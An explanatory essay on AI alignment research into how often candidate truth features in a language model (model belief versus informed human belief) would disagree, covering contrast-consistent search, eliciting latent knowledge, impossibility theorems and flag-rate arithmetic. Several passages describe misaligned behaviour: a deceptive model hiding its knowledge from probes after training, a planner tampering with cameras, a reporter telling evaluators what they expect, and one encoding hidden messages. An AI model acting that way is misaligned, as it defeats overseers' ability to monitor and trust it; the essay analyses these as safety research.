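# Disagreement between truth features: how often it would be flagged, and what abstaining would cost

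## Truth features, human-belief features and the disagreement flag

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A truth feature is a pattern in these activations that takes one value on true statements and another on false ones. Researchers look for such patterns because a model can write something false even when it has the information to do better. For instance, a model that learned from human text may repeat a common human mistake. But a model may have more than one such pattern. One might track what the model represents as true, and another what informed people would say is true.

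A question in geometry shows how a truth feature and a human-belief feature could disagree. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement, a rescaled square grid, gives a count that grows only slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The yes-or-no question is whether some arrangements beat the grid by a fixed power of *n*, reaching *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero and arbitrarily large *n*.

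Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false, but until May 2026 most informed people would have said it was true. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts believed Erdős. Timothy Gowers, one of the paper's nine authors, recalls thinking it quite unlikely that the conjecture was false and taking this to be the common view. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, told The Indian Express, in *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*, "Like most people, I was expecting a proof." On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

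Suppose someone had read two candidate features inside that model just after it found its proof. A model-belief feature, which tracks what the model itself believes, would have given a confident yes. A human-belief feature, which tracks what informed humans would say, would have given a fairly confident no. Both readings are hypothetical, since OpenAI published a proof but no activation measurements. They also depend on timing, because the model reached its answer through a long chain of reasoning. Before that reasoning, its activations on the question may have represented only the accepted opinion.

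A disagreement flag marks a question on which the surviving candidates, those that have behaved like truth on every test so far, give different answers. The geometry question would raise a contradiction flag, because the two candidates give opposite confident answers. A milder disagreement, in which only one candidate is confident, would raise a confidence-gap flag. For example, the Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and mathematicians have tried for decades to establish whether a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. A human-belief feature would presumably sit near 50/50 on that question, while the other candidate would give a confident reading if the model had worked out an answer. According to *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* in the Hindustan Times, two mathematicians claimed in November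 2026 that a fluid can do this.

### Probes and contrast-consistent search

Researchers read a feature with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and returns a number between 0 and 1. The obvious way to train a probe is on statements that humans have marked true or false, but this works only where humans know the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without these labels.

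The method starts from contrast pairs. It writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true and the other false, and the method needs no labels showing which. It runs both through the model and records the activations at the end of each. These activations differ partly because one version ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", so the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". This should make it harder for the probe to succeed merely by detecting the last word.

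The probe then gives each version a score, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version, and training pushes down this penalty, averaged over all the questions:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency, meaning that the probabilities of yes and no should add up to one. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence and is small only when one of the two scores is close to zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ to get a single answer, which in the first case is 0.85 for yes.

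The penalty does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so a probe with every answer reversed can satisfy it equally well. For each test set, Burns and colleagues therefore chose the labelling that gave the higher accuracy, which adds one bit of outside information and rules out any score below chance. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% across ten datasets and five models (they excluded a sixth model from the average because it had trained on most of the datasets). Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe with access to the correct labels gave 83.7%. A more suggestive result came from a single model, UnifiedQA. When the researchers placed wrongly answered questions before the real one, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

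CCS has lost much of its standing since then. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a possible probe with a perfect CCS score. They also showed that in practice the method tends to find whichever property is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix this by removing distracting properties before the search, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still builds its measures on CCS. But when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested CCS and a range of other methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, none performed reliably where another property stood out more than truth, where true and false examples came in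 very unequal numbers, or where some questions had no definite answer. CCS is now best thought of as one way to find candidates for a truth feature, and a low penalty is not evidence that a candidate represents truth.

### Burns's proposal

In December 2022, Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, set out a larger plan for a future model that knows more than people do. The plan assumes that such a model will represent whether a statement is true even when no human knows. Burns argued that if the model were given a series of very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, a good enough predictor of text should continue the pattern and answer the next hard question correctly, if it can. Keeping track of whether the text so far is true would help it do that. He put the chance that the assumption holds at around 75 to 80%, and most of that rested on the hope that developers could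 make it hold with the right prompt or a change in training if it did not hold by default.

Four hypotheses then carry the plan.

1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. It is often useful for predicting text to have worked out whether a claim is true, or whether a human would think so. It is seldom useful to have worked out whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt brings him up.
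2. Researchers can find all of these features and list them. A search like CCS turns up one, a further search looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.
3. One item on the list is the model's own belief about what is true.
4. Researchers can supply the little information still needed to pick that item out, and can do so without human labels.

Burns measured the "little information" in bits. Each bit halves the list of candidates, so one bit is enough to choose between two candidates and three bits are enough to choose among eight. He usually imagined one to three bits remaining, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't change the problem much. Other readers expected far longer lists. For the last step, Burns suggested using questions too hard for humans, on which a human-belief feature should not clearly indicate true or false.

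We can expect a language model to have a human-belief feature because it trains on text that people wrote. To predict the next word, it has to predict what people would say, including where they are wrong. This is true even when the model has better information than those people, so "what a human would say" remains worth computing alongside "what is the case". Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had only the human-belief feature, and that a separate model-belief feature would appear later, as models overtook people. If he was right, we can learn little from experiments on those models about how often the two features would disagree. He also allowed for a third possible feature, "what a misaligned AI system would say", meaning a system whose aims conflict with those of its makers.

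There is some evidence that a model can represent truth and opinion separately. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly orthogonal to a truth probe in the same model. But the paper also acknowledges that a truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement sounds rather than belief. The second hypothesis seems less well supported. Canavan and colleagues tried something similar, combining several unsupervised probes in the hope that at least one had found the truth, but this only partly helped.

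### Informed human belief and frontier questions

Informed human belief is the answer that competent people would give with the evidence and time available to them. The geometry problem shows why the limit on evidence and time matters. According to Bloom, finding the counterexample would have taken a good mathematician who spent significant time on the problem, seriously tried to disprove what Erdős kept saying was true, thought it worthwhile to extend the grid using more exotic number systems, and knew enough of a specialised branch of number theory to finish the job. People with each of these qualities existed, and many of the ideas were already in the literature. After seeing the proof, the mathematicians found a simpler route through part of it. If informed human belief meant whatever people could work out in principle, it would have been "yes" all along, but in April 2026 competent people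 would have said "no".

A frontier question is one where informed humans have no settled answer, or a wrong one, and a model may know better. The Navier–Stokes problem qualifies because it has no settled answer, and the unit distance problem qualified in April 2026 because humans had the wrong one. People find it much harder to notice that an answer is wrong than that it is missing. Gowers writes that he had given the unit distance problem a little thought and that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

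Both categories change over time. Once the nine mathematicians had checked and rewritten the proof, informed human belief about the unit distance problem went from no to yes, and the problem left the frontier. The two candidates should then agree, but only in a model that has learned of the change. In a model whose training text ends in April 2026, a human-belief feature would still give the old answer, and a flag would still fire on a question that people had since settled.

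The change can also be gradual. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. He had used Claude, the company's model, to produce 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that two independent groups declared the proof correct the next day. A more cautious article in the same newspaper quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99% certain, and notes that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge does not yet fully understand parts of the argument. Informed human belief concerns only the answer people would give, so it can be nearly settled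 while the explanation is still missing.

### Three policies

Suppose Burns's last step fails, leaving a developer with a short list of candidates and no way to tell which is the model's own belief. The developer can choose one candidate and use its answer everywhere, abstain on disagreement by answering only where all the candidates agree, or defer on disagreement by passing each flagged question to humans and using their answer. The table shows these policies applied to a model with two candidates, assuming the model already holds the answers that AI-assisted work later produced.

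| Question | Choose one candidate | Abstain on disagreement | Defer on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can an arrangement of points beat the grid by a fixed power of *n*? (April 2026) | Yes from the model-belief feature, no from the human-belief feature | No answer | No (wrong) |
| Can a calm fluid reach infinite speed unpushed? (before anyone claimed a solution) | Yes from the model-belief feature, near 50/50 from the human-belief feature | No answer | No answer, since humans have none |

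Of these policies, only choosing can provide an answer people lack, and only choosing can introduce serious new errors. A developer who picks the human-belief feature by mistake gets errors people were already making, but picking "what a misaligned AI system would say" produces falsehoods on exactly the questions where nobody can catch them.

With two candidates, deferring gives the same answers as using the human-belief feature, assuming that the probe reads the feature correctly and that the feature is up to date. When the candidates agree, the developer can use either one, and when they disagree, the developer uses the human answer. Both deferring and abstaining work without anyone knowing which candidate is which. Both are also limited to answers that informed humans would have given, and abstaining gives no answer to flagged questions.

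Deferring also gives people information through the flag itself, a benefit the table omits. Gowers remarks that the bare hint to look for a counterexample would have been more useful than its length suggests, because it contradicted what everyone assumed. A contradiction flag on the unit distance problem would have given much the same hint, and it might have changed some people's minds.

Whether abstaining is a sensible default therefore depends on how often the candidates would disagree, both on the questions people ordinarily ask and on frontier questions. It also depends on how many errors abstaining would avoid when the candidates disagree, and how many correct answers it would give up.

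## Why the candidates agree on checkable questions and part beyond them

Two candidates can agree on every question people can check and still track different things. The standard example comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot see the facts themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The footage would then look fine whatever had happened, even though the model had worked out the tampering in order to predict the footage.

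### The diamond and the camera

In the usual version of the story, the system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they know what happened, and hope its answers will stay correct in scenes they cannot follow.

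Two different reporters would do perfectly in that training. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of where the diamond is and translates it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the human simulator as translating the observations correctly, then filling in everything unseen by reasoning within the human's model of the world.

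The table shows how each candidate would answer the question about the diamond. The cases of the intact diamond and the hacked camera come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions to the problem. The cases of the visible theft and the dead camera extend the same reasoning.

| Situation | Footage | Human simulator | Direct translator | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
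| Diamond in place, camera working | Diamond | Yes | Yes | None |
| Diamond gone, camera working | Empty pedestal | No | No | None |
| Diamond gone, camera hacked | Diamond | Yes | No | Contradiction |
| Diamond gone, camera dead | Blank | Near 50/50 | No | Confidence gap |

The comparison also applies to truth features, because a probe is a very small reporter. A probe that reads the human-belief feature behaves like the human simulator, and one that reads the model-belief feature behaves like the direct translator.

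A contest entry by Sam Marks shows how abruptly the direct translator and the human simulator can start to disagree. A robber tries to steal the diamond by raising a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. For nine attempts the camera catches the movement, and both reporters answer that the diamond is gone. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, since almost nothing in the room has changed, but the human simulator now answers that it is there. Comparing the two reporters on the first nine attempts would have given no sign of this disagreement.

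Marks proposed to exploit this by penalising any reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult, however. If the predictor represents the room as something like a list of sentences, inserting "not" into one of them barely alters the list but reverses that sentence's meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply too, and the penalty could favour the human simulator.

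### Truthful answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what influences what. Points on the graph stand for facts about the world, decisions the AI system makes, or rewards it receives in training. An arrow into a decision shows information the system has when it decides.

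Their running example is a system that answers questions about the weather using a report containing the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system may be able to infer whether the sun was out, but the report does not record it. Because the developers see only the same report, they cannot check an answer about sunshine against the sunshine itself, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. A variable is latent for someone who does not directly observe it, and ELK concerns variables that are latent for whoever asks the questions.

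Friedl and colleagues then draw the diagram twice, once as the world really is and once as the system takes it to be. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* really equals *y*. It is honest if *y* is the system's own best guess, which means that for every other possible value *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*)

where *o* is everything the system observes and the probabilities come from the system's own version of the diagram. A football referee who relies on a linesman with a 99% accuracy rate will occasionally make a wrong offside call that is honest but not truthful. A referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes will also make honest mistakes, although in his case better judgement would have prevented them.

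Friedl and colleagues prove that when a system is sufficiently capable and its observations settle the answer, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones (Theorem 4.1). Rewarding true answers would encourage honesty if the judge were infallible, because the system would do best by giving its best guess. But the judges are people, or procedures that people have designed, and they make mistakes.

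### What correct feedback cannot settle

Theorem 5.1 covers judges who make mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and always overlooks one kind of bug. A system that learns this pattern will sometimes have one best guess about the code and a different one about the engineer's label. Since the reward depends on matching the label, the best policy is to give the engineer's answer. Friedl and colleagues conclude that every robustly capable system, meaning one that finds the best-rewarded policy in each circumstance, will be an evaluation simulator. This is their more general name for the human simulator, since the judge need not be human. Random mistakes by the engineer may not cause this problem, because the system cannot predict them and the true answer can remain its best guess of the label.

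The proof of Theorem 5.1 covers almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single reward, if the best answer depends on the state of the world and giving an answer does not change the world it describes. A question to a chatbot about a past event fits these conditions reasonably well, but a forecast that people act on may not.

Theorem 5.2 matters most for disagreement flags. The engineer now labels every training example correctly but would miss some subtle bugs in code outside the training set. A system might acquire the goal of saying what is true of the code, or the goal of saying what the engineer would conclude about it. Both goals lead to the same answers on the training examples, so a system that pursues the engineer's conclusion everywhere gets a perfect score. If the training method does not favour any of the systems with perfect scores over the others, it may produce that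 one. Friedl and colleagues therefore conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the training method doesn't favour any solution. Real training methods do tend to favour some, often the simpler ones. If reporting one's own belief is simpler than working out what a person would conclude, training might produce honest systems fairly reliably. The theorem doesn't establish which is simpler. It also requires only one situation outside training where the judge is wrong, so it gives no estimate of how common such situations are.

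Friedl and colleagues make two further assumptions that limit which questions the theorems cover. One is that everyone makes the best possible use of their own picture of the world. Mistakes can then come from missing information, as with the hacked camera, or from a wrong picture, as with the referee who suspects bribery, but not from a failure to think a problem through. The mathematicians who expected Erdős to be right about the unit distance problem had all the observations they needed but had not done the reasoning. The formal result therefore does not strictly apply to them, but the argument behind Theorem 5.2 seems to carry over, since it requires only that the labels are right in training and that the judges would be wrong elsewhere.

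The other assumption is that people and the system describe the world using the same variables. A far more capable model might understand some subject without any concept that corresponds to what people are asking about. It would then be unclear what the model-belief feature should show, and a flag on such a question would be hard to interpret.

### What this means for flags

The theorems concern whole systems, but a developer who tests candidate truth features against labels faces the same ambiguity. Every remaining candidate has matched the labels on the questions people can check, so the candidates must largely agree with one another on those questions. If two candidates each answer 98% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, they can disagree on at most 4% of them, because they disagree only when exactly one is wrong. Some of those disagreements will be read-out errors, in which a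 probe reads its feature incorrectly, so the features themselves may disagree even less often.

The flag rate on checkable questions is low because of how the developer selected the candidates. It would be just as low whether the candidates agreed on every frontier question or disagreed on all of them. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. A label can separate two candidates only if it is correct and they differ on that question, and the human-belief feature differs from the truth mostly on questions that people cannot label correctly.

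Wrong labels create a different problem, by the same reasoning as Theorem 5.1. Suppose a test set compiled in April 2026 had marked Erdős's conjecture as true, along with other mistakes that informed people shared. The human-belief feature would have scored higher on it than the model-belief feature. A developer who kept only the top-scoring candidates might then have discarded the feature they were looking for, and flags would have become rarer because that feature was missing.

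Friedl and colleagues restrict their impossibility result to training that depends on behaviour. They leave the use of a model's internals to future work and mention feedback from interpretability methods as one possibility. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) searches a model's internals for activation patterns that point to the truth even when the model's output is false. Two systems that behave identically in training may still differ inside, and a probe might detect the difference.

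However, access to the internals does not guarantee that the human simulator can be ruled out. The reporter in the diamond story already receives all of the predictor's activations, and the Alignment Research Center describes several attempts to use them for this purpose. One idea was to penalise reporters that draw on many activations, in the hope that the direct translator would need fewer. But sometimes a few activations are enough to determine what a person will believe and yet too few to determine what is true, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator. Another idea was to recognise the human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. The centre's counterexample is a scrambled version of the human simulator that gives the same answers but is useless for any other prediction about people.

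These counterexamples are imagined, and the centre was looking for methods that would work however a network represented the world. They show that reading internals can fail. How often it would fail in an actual language model is an empirical question. If truth has a simple representation, such as a single direction in the activations, the direct translator could easily be the simpler reporter.

### Ignorance and error

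The dead camera and the hacked camera in the table correspond to two human failings, ignorance and error. When the screen is blank, people know that they cannot tell whether the diamond is there, which should produce a confidence-gap flag if the model knows the answer. When the hacked camera shows a diamond, people are sure of something false, which should produce a contradiction flag.

Burns's method for identifying the model's own belief relies on questions too hard for any human. On such a question, he expected the human-belief feature to be at about 50/50 and the model's belief to be a confident true or false.

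Ansh Radhakrishnan, a commenter on the proposal, objected in *All of Ansh Radhakrishnan's Comments + Replies* that the part of a model that simulates humans could be quite confident on questions where the two features disagree. He thought this especially likely when people believe they have all the relevant information but someone is deceiving them, or when they overlook a subtle fact that the model has picked up, and he did not find such situations far-fetched. Burns agreed that there are plenty of examples, but pointed out that researchers can choose test questions on which they know people have no real opinion. Radhakrishnan accepted that he had misunderstood the method and that it might "just work".

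Burns's reply seems right about identifying the feature, though choosing the questions takes more care than it may appear to. People may have opinions about a problem even when it is unsolved. In April 2026 a researcher could easily have put the unit distance problem on a list of questions too hard for humans, and the test would have found two confident candidates and no way to choose between them. Better test questions would be ones that divide experts or concern details nobody has looked into.

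The reply does not help with flags, because a deployed system must handle whatever questions its users bring. Some will involve human error, and nobody can screen those out in advance, since people do not know which of their confident beliefs are wrong. A developer who looks only for confidence gaps would miss all of them. The frequency of each kind of flag depends partly on how often informed people are mistaken, which has to be estimated from records of their past mistakes.

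This test also conflicts in practice with contrast-consistent search (CCS). The CCS penalty rewards confidence, so a search run on questions that humans cannot answer would tend to miss a human-belief feature that correctly indicated uncertainty there. It would make more sense to find the candidates on ordinary questions and then read them on hard ones.

### A confident candidate that knows nothing

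Even when people don't know the answer, a confident reading may not reflect any knowledge. Several contest entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to what happens in the predictor. The human simulator gives the same answer for a real picture of the diamond and a faked one, so rewarding varied answers should put it at a disadvantage. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers without learning anything about the diamond.

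Like the human simulator, this reporter first works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, and how probable each one is. It then samples one of those situations, using the predictor's activations as random numbers, and answers every question as though that situation were real. When the camera is dead, for example, it might say that the diamond is gone and that the thief left by the roof. Its answers are confident and consistent with one another, but they contain no more information about the vault than a person watching the footage has.

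A candidate of this kind would pass Burns's test. It would look exactly like the belief of a model that knows more than humans do when compared with a human-belief feature at 50/50. Confidence-gap flags would appear across the frontier questions, and a developer might conclude that abstaining withheld a lot of knowledge when it actually withheld guesses. The reverse mistake is also possible, because if the list held both this candidate and the real model-belief feature, the two would agree by chance on about half of the evenly balanced questions.

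How worrying this is depends on what would create such a candidate. In the contest, it appears because someone rewards varied answers, and it has an advantage only if simulating a person is much easier than translating directly. Ordinary training to predict text has no obvious reward for varied answers. The confidence term in CCS adds some pressure in that direction, but a probe as simple as the ones Burns and colleagues used could hardly sample a possible world by itself. The model would already have to be computing something similar.

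Entrants most often tried to exclude this reporter by requiring its answers to be useful to a second AI system, for instance in guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers should be of little use. The centre replied that the reporter could turn its answers into a code. People have no idea of the truth on many questions, so the reporter could choose its answers to those questions to pass information to the second system. Entrants then added rules that forced the answers to be consistent with one another, which makes such a code much harder to construct. The centre could defeat these versions only by supposing that the world contains enough loosely connected details, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, for the code to work. It considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded the improved proposals prizes.

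Researchers could also apply consistency rules of this kind to truth features, and could repeat each question with different wording or an added irrelevant sentence. A candidate that reflects knowledge should give the same reading each time, while the reading from one that draws on arbitrary details of the activations would probably change.

### Missing flags

Radhakrishnan's second concern was that the flags might not appear at all. A deceptive model that understood its own situation might perform well throughout training to seem cooperative. Once in use, it might produce only activations that match what the human simulator would believe. In the diamond story, both readings for the hacked camera would then be yes, and the abstaining policy would accept that answer even though the diamond was gone.

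Radhakrishnan described this as close to a worst case, although he thought it serious enough to call for some check during training that the human simulator was not winning out. Burns had excluded it by assuming that the model does not actively try to obscure its representations. Concealment would also be difficult. A model has to compute with its superior knowledge somewhere to use it, so a probe in the right place might find that knowledge while the model is doing a task that needs it. Hiding it looks much easier when someone only shows the model a statement and reads its activations, which is how most probes work.

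Flags can also be missing without any deception. Burns worried that a model might contain knowledge that isn't connected to sentences. MuZero, which plays board games better than any person, has its own concepts for judging a position but no language to express them. A language model might likewise use some knowledge for certain tasks but never for judging whether a written statement is true. Another commenter suggested that the feature people take for truth might track what generally accurate authors would say. Such a feature would do well on new questions but repeat the mistakes that accurate authors share. Burns thought this was likely in many settings, but expected truth itself to be useful for predicting text in at least some.

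If no flag fires on a frontier question, the model's answer may match the accepted one, the model may have no more information than people do, or it may have information that the probes don't reach. The model's work can sometimes show which explanation is right. Mathematicians could check the disproof of Erdős's conjecture that OpenAI's model produced, so it would have revealed the disagreement even if every candidate feature had still followed accepted opinion.

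## Calculating how often a flag would fire

Suppose a model represents both its own belief and informed human belief, and the probes read both correctly. The flag rate on yes-or-no questions is then how often exactly one of the two beliefs is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree, because each question has only one wrong answer, so no contradiction is flagged.

Suppose informed humans would get a share *H* of the questions wrong, the model would get a share *M* wrong, and both would be wrong on a share *B*. Then humans alone are wrong on *H* − *B* and the model alone on *M* − *B*, so

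contradiction rate = *H* + *M* − 2*B*

### Ten thousand questions

The table applies this to 10,000 questions. Its numbers, like those in all the later worked examples, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 8,850 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Humans wrong | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,650 | 350 | 10,000 |

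Flags fire on 150 + 800 = 950 questions, or 9.5%. The model is right on 800 of them, or 84%, and abstaining would withhold those correct answers. The share is this high because the model is more accurate than humans. If both made equally many mistakes, the model would be right on half of the flagged questions.

The flag rate depends on both error rates and on how many mistakes humans and the model share. With humans wrong on 10% of questions and the model on 3.5%, flags would fire on 6.5% if humans shared all of the model's mistakes and on 13.5% if they shared none. If the mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 35 of 10,000 questions, and the flag rate would be 12.8%. The overlap in the example is set at 200 questions because a model that learned from human text will probably repeat many human mistakes.

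Flags would remain even if the model improved. If the model in the example made no mistakes, the 150 flags on its own errors would disappear, but the 200 errors it used to share with humans would be flagged. The rate would rise from 9.5% to 10%, the human error rate.

The count would also change if the questions had more than two possible answers, because humans and the model could then both be wrong but give different answers. If there were four options and wrong answers were picked at random, they would differ on two-thirds of the 200 questions that both get wrong, bringing the total to about 1,083 flags, or 10.8%.

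### Questions on which humans have no opinion

Adding 500 questions on which humans have no opinion and the model is confident raises the total to 1,450 flags on 10,500 questions, or 13.8%, because all 500 raise confidence-gap flags. The example includes no figure for how often the model is right on these 500, so the 84% does not apply to them.

This count assumes that the probe for human belief stays near 50/50 when humans are undecided, which probes often fail to do. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of maths solutions and political value judgements. Ideally, the value judgements would have received intermediate scores, but many of the methods scored them at least as confidently as the maths. If a probe turned each undecided reading into a confident yes or no at random, about 250 of the 500 readings would match the model's answer and raise no flag. The overall rate would fall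 to 11.4%, and the other 250 would look like contradictions of human opinion even though humans are undecided.

### Read-out error

Suppose the two features truly differ on a share *d* of questions, and exactly one of the two probes misreads its feature with probability *h*. That single misreading hides a real difference or creates a false one. If both probes misread, both answers flip, and the comparison comes out as if neither had. So long as misreadings are equally common whether or not the features differ,

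observed flag rate = *d*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *d*)*h*

If each probe misreads 5% of questions, independently of the other, then *h* = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. The table shows the results for 10,000 questions.

| True difference | Real flags | False flags | Observed flag rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 181 | 931 | 11.1% | 16% |
| 9.5% | 860 | 860 | 17.2% | 50% |
| 30% | 2,715 | 665 | 33.8% | 80% |

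The middle row is the earlier example, with 950 real differences. The probes now miss 90 of them and raise 860 false flags. Across the table, real differences become fifteen times as common, but the observed rate only triples.

A developer who knew *h* could work backwards to the true difference:

*d* = (observed rate − *h*) / (1 − 2*h*)

When real differences are rare, however, a small error in *h* changes the result a lot. An observed rate of 11.1% implies real differences on 2% of questions if each probe misreads 5% of them, but on 4.1% if each misreads 4%.

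Read-out error is hard to measure that precisely, because a probe that gives a wrong answer may have misread the feature or correctly read a mistaken belief. Very easy questions help, since the model's belief is almost certainly right, but their error rates may not carry over to hard questions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on four Llama and Gemma models using statements that take different numbers of steps to check. The probes were almost perfect on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They were less reliable when the model had to count how many cities on a list were in Germany, or check a calculation with several operations. If each probe misread 15% of hard questions, *h* would be 25.5%. With a true difference of 30%, the observed rate would then be 40.2%, and only about 56% of the flags would be real.

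### When probes make the same mistakes

The value of 9.5% for *h* assumes that the two probes err independently. If each probe misreads 5% of questions, and *c* is the share of questions that both misread, then *h* = 2(5% − *c*). If half of each probe's errors are shared, *h* falls to 5%. For a true difference of 2%, the observed rate is then 6.8%, and 28% of the flags are real. If all the errors are shared, *h* is zero and every flag is real.

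Shared errors make the flags more reliable, but they also make agreement between the probes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In the last case, both probes reverse their answers on 5% of questions, and the abstaining policy accepts nearly all of those answers without a flag. A low flag rate can therefore mean either that the probes are accurate or that they make the same errors.

For example, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Probes from layers 4 to 10 systematically classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. Two early-layer probes would therefore agree on almost every negated statement and both be wrong, while an early-layer probe and a middle-layer probe would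 disagree on almost all of them.

Probes can also share errors by detecting the same wrong property. On a set of political claims, most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested picked up a claim's political leaning instead of its truth. Two probes that both did this would agree whether or not the claims were true.

Probe errors may also be more common on questions where the features truly differ, since those questions are likely to be difficult. If the features truly differ on 2% of questions, and exactly one probe misreads on 30% of those and 5% of the others, the flag would fire on 6.3% of all questions. Only 22% of the flags would mark real differences, and the probes would miss 30% of the real differences.

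### More than two candidates

When three yes-or-no answers are not all the same, they split two against one, and exactly two of the three pairs disagree. Adding up the three pairwise rates therefore counts each flagged question twice, so

rate of any disagreement = ½(*d*₁₂ + *d*₁₃ + *d*₂₃)

where *d*₁₂ is the share of questions on which candidates 1 and 2 differ, and so on.

Suppose the model in the main example also represents what a misaligned AI system would say. This third candidate differs from the model's belief on 3% of questions and from human belief on 10.5%, while model and human belief differ on 9.5%, as before. These three rates sum to 23%, and the flag rate is half of that, or 11.5%. The misaligned candidate differs from the model's belief on 300 questions. On 100 of them it matches human belief, so those questions were already flagged. On the other 200, human and model belief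 agree, so these flags are new.

Burns suggested a use for those 300 questions in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. A developer who had both candidates but didn't know which was which would still know that the misaligned one lies wherever the two disagree. If lying takes deliberate effort, those lies should be easier to predict from the misaligned candidate's own representations than from the model-belief feature's, and that difference would let the developer identify the misaligned candidate.

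With four candidates, the pairwise rates no longer determine the flag rate. Three pairs disagree if the answers split three against one, and four pairs disagree if they split two against two. The flag rate therefore lies between a quarter and a third of the sum of the pairwise rates.

Adding a candidate can never reduce how often at least two candidates disagree, and noise alone can make disagreement very common. For example, if ten copies of a single feature are each wrong on 5% of questions, independently of one another, all ten are right on 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of questions. At least two therefore disagree on about 40%.

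A developer could raise a flag only when at least two of the ten features disagree with the rest, which would cut the rate to 8.6%. But if the real model-belief feature were the only one of its kind on the list, this rule would raise no flag when that feature alone disagreed. It would be better to identify the copies first and combine them. A clear majority of the ten would give the copied feature's answer on all but about 6 questions in 100,000. The developer could then compare the combined reading with the other candidates. This works only if the copies err independently, and the developer has to avoid merging two features that differ only on rare questions.

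### How many truth-like features there are

The number of candidates affects how often a flag would fire. If there were 1,024 noisy copies, each with a 5% error rate, at least one would differ from the rest on practically every question. Burns expected only a few candidates to remain and thought that even 1,024 would not change the problem much, which may be true for identifying the model's belief.

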